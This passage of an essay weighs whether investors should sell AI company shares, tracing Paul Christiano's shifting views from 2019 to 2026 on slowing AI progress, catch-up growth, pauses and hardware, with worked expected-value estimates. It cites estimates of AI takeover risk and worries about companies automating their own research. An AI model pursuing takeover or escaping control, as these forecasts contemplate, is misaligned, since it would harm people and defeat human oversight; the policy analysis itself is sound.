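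Berk and van Binsbergen recommend that concerned investors buy shares and use their votes to change what companies do. Investors have little opportunity to do this at Anthropic, because a separate trust elects most of its board.

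## Christiano's views on faster AI progress, and what they imply for AI shares

The estimates so far measure how much money a sale of shares keeps out of AI companies. The value of divesting is how much it slows those companies multiplied by how much good the slowing does, and Christiano's analysis of divestment covers only the first factor. He could take the second for granted with oil and factory-farmed chickens, since anyone who wants to divest from them already thinks the world should produce less of them. The benefit of slower AI progress is more contested, and Christiano has changed his mind about it.

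He has also made a rough guess at how much extra investment speeds up AI progress. In early 2023, in the comments on his post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, discussed how much the release of ChatGPT had accelerated it. Habryka thought the release had drawn an extra $10 billion into AI, on top of total investment of $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano guessed that an increase of that size, if it lasted a single year, would bring advanced AI forward by less than a week.

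If each dollar of shares sold reduces AI investment by 7 cents, as in the earlier illustration, a $1 billion sale reduces it by $70 million. At Christiano's rate, that delays AI by up to about 70 minutes. Habryka thought that money aimed directly at advanced AI might matter three to five times as much as other AI investment, which would raise the figure to between four and six hours. But AI investment has grown a lot since 2023, so a $70 million reduction probably causes a shorter delay now.

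### Roughly neutral in 2019

In the 2019 interview with 80,000 Hours, shortly before they discussed divestment, Wiblin asked Christiano whether people should be happy if all AI work, on both safety and capabilities, went 20% faster. Christiano said it didn't matter much for alignment. Faster progress would bring both the problems and the solutions sooner, so the long-term effects would roughly cancel out, and he found the smaller effects too hard to reason about to say whether they were good or bad. The main upside he saw was that people and animals over the next 100 years would benefit from AI sooner.

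Christiano thought people could affect the long term by changing what the field works on. Companies will solve the problems that stop AI from being useful, because they can't sell it otherwise, so he wanted people who cared about the long term to work on problems that companies could leave unsolved and still make money.

Christiano did not apply these views to shares, but they imply that an investor who sells AI shares achieves little, even if the sale leads the companies to spend less. If speeding up the whole field is neutral, so is slowing it down. Someone who cares mainly about the next century might do slight harm by selling. On this view, an investor could hold AI shares without much worry and give the profits to alignment research. The exception would be an investor who could move capital from a careless developer to a careful one, since that might affect how companies build AI as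 well as when.

### The argument about a later jump

Christiano also gave a reason why faster progress in 2019 might be good, which drew on his earlier picture of AI development. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that AI would probably transform the world gradually, because somebody would work out how to build a slightly worse version of a powerful system before anybody built the system itself. He called this a slow takeoff, which he defined as the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The name is a little misleading, since weaker AI systems would already be having enormous effects before the most powerful ones arrived. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

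A gradual path is more likely if people invest as AI improves. In 2019 Christiano reasoned that if developers already use most of the computing power they can get, later progress has to wait for more hardware, and the chip industry is hard to speed up. If they hold back until AI can obviously replace a lot of human labour, they will all rush in at once. He called the result a "whiplash effect". The rush would leave less time between when alignment problems become obvious and when failing to solve them is catastrophic.

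Christiano used the same argument in January 2023 to defend his work on RLHF, which critics blamed for making AI more profitable. He wrote that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then scale it up more abruptly. He thought it would be much better if the training run that produces transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because developers can multiply their spending very quickly when it starts low. He expected effects like these to cancel most of the benefit of a slowdown.

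### Why he came to favour delay

In October 2023 Christiano said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that slower AI development was on balance "quite good", though he still expected a slowdown to be followed by faster progress. He guessed that if developers lost a year now, they would recover half of it, or perhaps two-thirds, by making the easy improvements faster afterwards. The net delay would be four to six months.

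He now thought those months were worth having. Governments and the public had started to take AI seriously after ChatGPT, so they could use extra time to debate policy and set up institutions. His view of what the world would do with that time had changed more than his model of AI progress. He said that a ten-year pause would be much more useful in 2023 than two years earlier.

He made an exception for hardware. If companies stopped developing AI but kept making chips and building data centres, he thought the pause would be harmful, because developers would come back to a much larger stock of computing power. He doubted this would happen, since Nvidia needs AI companies to buy its chips. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, also from October 2023, he wrote that a global, well-enforced pause that included hardware would reduce risk. He called the effects of a Western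 pause that excluded hardware "more ambiguous", partly because it would drive development to places with laxer rules.

For an investor, it therefore matters what the company would have bought with the missing money. If the company trains fewer models while chip factories keep expanding, the effect is a tiny version of the pause that Christiano disliked, but this is not the case if it orders fewer chips. AI companies now spend so much on data centres that a higher cost of capital would probably reduce hardware orders, which is the more favourable case for divestment. This is an inference from Christiano's views on pauses, and he has not discussed divestment in these terms.

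### What he said in November 2026

In the 2023 interview Christiano put the chance of extremely powerful AI by 2030 at about 15%. Three years later he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. By superintelligence he meant AI much better than humans at almost everything. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. In 2019 he had given about a 10% chance that humanity would ever mishandle AI badly enough to lose most of the value of the future. The 2019 and 2026 risk estimates don't measure quite the same thing, but the later one is similar in size and covers only one year.

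*On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a passage in which his main short-term worry is that AI companies are automating their own research. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he also wanted companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft, which might take six to twelve months. Otherwise, if a company later saw its models becoming dangerous and slowed down, a rival could steal its methods and race ahead. In 2019 he had thought that faster progress now might make later progress easier to manage, but the theft argument implies that better algorithms now make it harder to slow down later.

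He said that few people shared this view and that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board. Selling shares is also a clumsy way to act on it, because a company facing slightly higher capital costs may delay a data centre without cutting its algorithm research, or it may spend less on security.

A week before the podcast, Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He opened by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*; Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). *Driverless* reports that he called a takeover in that period "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible, but hoped the true risk was lower because governments might step in.

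### Whether progress would catch up after a delay

Other people worried about AI disagree about how much a later jump should count against slowing down now. Katja Grace (2026) argued in *Live disagreements with people around me* that stopping too little is far more dangerous than stopping too much. She considered badly designed regulation mostly one of the less dangerous mistakes, because it usually slows things down as a side effect. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible. He thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that an early pause would buy time to negotiate with China. If the world needs that much time, losing half of each year's delay to later catch-up is a reason to delay for longer.

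One commenter on Christiano's post about responsible scaling policies rejected the premise, citing AI Impacts research that found no historical case of a "hardware overhang", in which unused computing power builds up and then causes a jump. The commenter also argued that scaling up AI models attracts investment in chips. If so, slowing the scaling would also slow that investment, leaving less unused hardware to cause a jump. Christiano's remark about Nvidia's need for customers supports the same conclusion.

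On the other side, a participant in the 2023 debate over *AI pause will likely backfire* argued that progress might partly catch up after a temporary slowdown, so that powerful AI arrives later but "crunch time" is shorter. Crunch time is the last stretch before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones. Christiano wrote in his RLHF post that most effective safety work would happen then. Anyone who agrees could welcome a later arrival date and still see the shorter crunch time as a loss. A speaker in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) raised a related political worry, saying, "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

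These objections apply better to a pause with an end date than to divestment. Divestment keeps capital slightly more expensive for as long as investors stay out, so there is no set date when progress would rebound. The big technology companies are also already borrowing heavily to build data centres, which leaves less room for the sudden rise in spending that Christiano feared in 2019. And if superintelligence might be a year away, crunch time has probably begun, and a delay now would lengthen it. Catch-up growth therefore probably cancels less of a delay today than the half to two-thirds he guessed in 2023, though nobody has measured it.

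### What a higher value on delay does to the choice

In the earlier illustration, an investor who would pay 10 cents a year to keep out a dollar of capital should sell about $9,300 of shares. The amount is proportional to what they would pay, so at 1 cent they should sell about $930, and an investor who holds Christiano's 2019 view should sell nothing.

If the risk is high enough, even a very short delay can be valuable. Suppose, for illustration, that delaying advanced AI by a year would lower the chance of a takeover by 5 percentage points. If a $1 billion sale delays AI by an hour, it lowers that chance by about 1 in 175,000, and a $1,000 sale lowers it by about 1 in 175 billion. Since a takeover would put eight billion lives at stake, the $1,000 sale saves about a twentieth of a life on average, at a cost of 40 cents a year. Catch-up growth and the rise in AI investment since 2023 might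 shrink the benefit by a factor of 20, to about two thousandths of a life, which would still be very cheap.

The same assumption makes donations more valuable. The METR employee who argued for holding technology shares and donating the profits measured both the harm and the benefit in dollars of AI spending. If each dollar cut from AI spending is worth ten times as much, the harm and the benefit both grow tenfold, so the better option stays the same. A donor who raised the chance of a six-month delay by 1 in 4,000 would, in expectation, delay AI by about as much time as investors who sold $1 billion of shares.

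The balance can shift if the donations would pay for something other than slowing AI. Valuing delay more then favours selling, unless people value it more because they think the risk of takeover is higher, which would make alignment research more valuable too.

Christiano's recent forecasts also strengthen Tallinn's worry that profits may arrive too late to donate. An investor who believes the forecasts should donate soon, which usually means selling the shares or giving them to a charity that sells them. Either way, the sale also withdraws capital from the AI company.
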